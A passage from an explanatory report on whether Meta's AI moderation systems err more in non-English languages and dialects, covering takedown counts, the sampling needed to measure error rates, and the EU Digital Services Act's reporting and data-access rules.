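The employees say that the systems perform poorly outside English, but the published accounts don't show whether they perform worse than the reviewers they replaced. Anonymous staff may have seen failures that don't show up in the company's averages. They may also remember the worst cases best, and watching colleagues lose their jobs may have biased them against the systems. Their reports are a good reason to demand figures by language, but they can't replace those figures.

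### Takedown counts and political accounts

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). These counts can't be used as an error rate because they don't show how many takedowns were wrong or how many acceptable accounts Meta left alone. The increase could also have come from more people hearing of the group and reporting their cases to it, or from more accounts breaking the rules. The 2026 count also covers more than two months before Meta's March announcement.

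According to the article, monitors saw restrictions surge during political events in Brazil, the EU, Turkey and the United States. These surges would not by themselves be evidence of language bias, even if every removal was wrong. An American activist who posts in standard English can lose an account because of a badly written policy, a government request or a spike in workload. Opponents can also organise mass reporting, which some of the Maghrebi users in Elswah's study admitted to using against accounts they found abusive. Showing language bias would require finding that Meta removes Turkish posts more often than English posts with the same political message under the same policy.

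### The data that would settle it

Meta could answer the question by sampling posts from each language and major dialect, including posts it left up. Speakers of each language or dialect would label the posts without seeing the original decision, and Meta would publish the false positive and false negative rates of its reviewers and its new system on those same posts. It would also need to report results separately for each policy, so that good performance on scams couldn't hide poor performance on hate speech.

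About 1,100 acceptable posts per group are enough to distinguish a false positive rate of 2% from one of 4%, by the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power). False negatives are harder to measure because violations are rare. In Twitter's view-weighted sample, where 2% of tweets were abusive, finding 1,000 abusive tweets would take about 47,000 labels. A platform could reduce the work by also sampling posts that users have reported or a model has scored as likely violations, then weighting the results to match the platform as a whole.

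Successful appeals are easy to count but are a poor measure of moderation errors. BSR noted that wrongful penalties stayed in place for users who didn't appeal, and people who distrust a platform may be less likely to try. Appeals against removals also miss abuse that the system never flagged.

Articles 15 and 42 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already require very large platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, broken down by each official language of the member states. The rule covers Maltese and Irish, but not Arabic, Tamil, Swahili or Quechua. It also doesn't require separate figures for dialects, so a platform could comply without reporting how accurately it moderates posts in AAE or Palestinian Arabic.

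Article 40(4) of the same law may help more, because it lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. *Lost in Moderation* points out that this right doesn't cover Jigsaw, even though Google owns it, so researchers still have to send Perspective posts in a dialect to see how it scores them.
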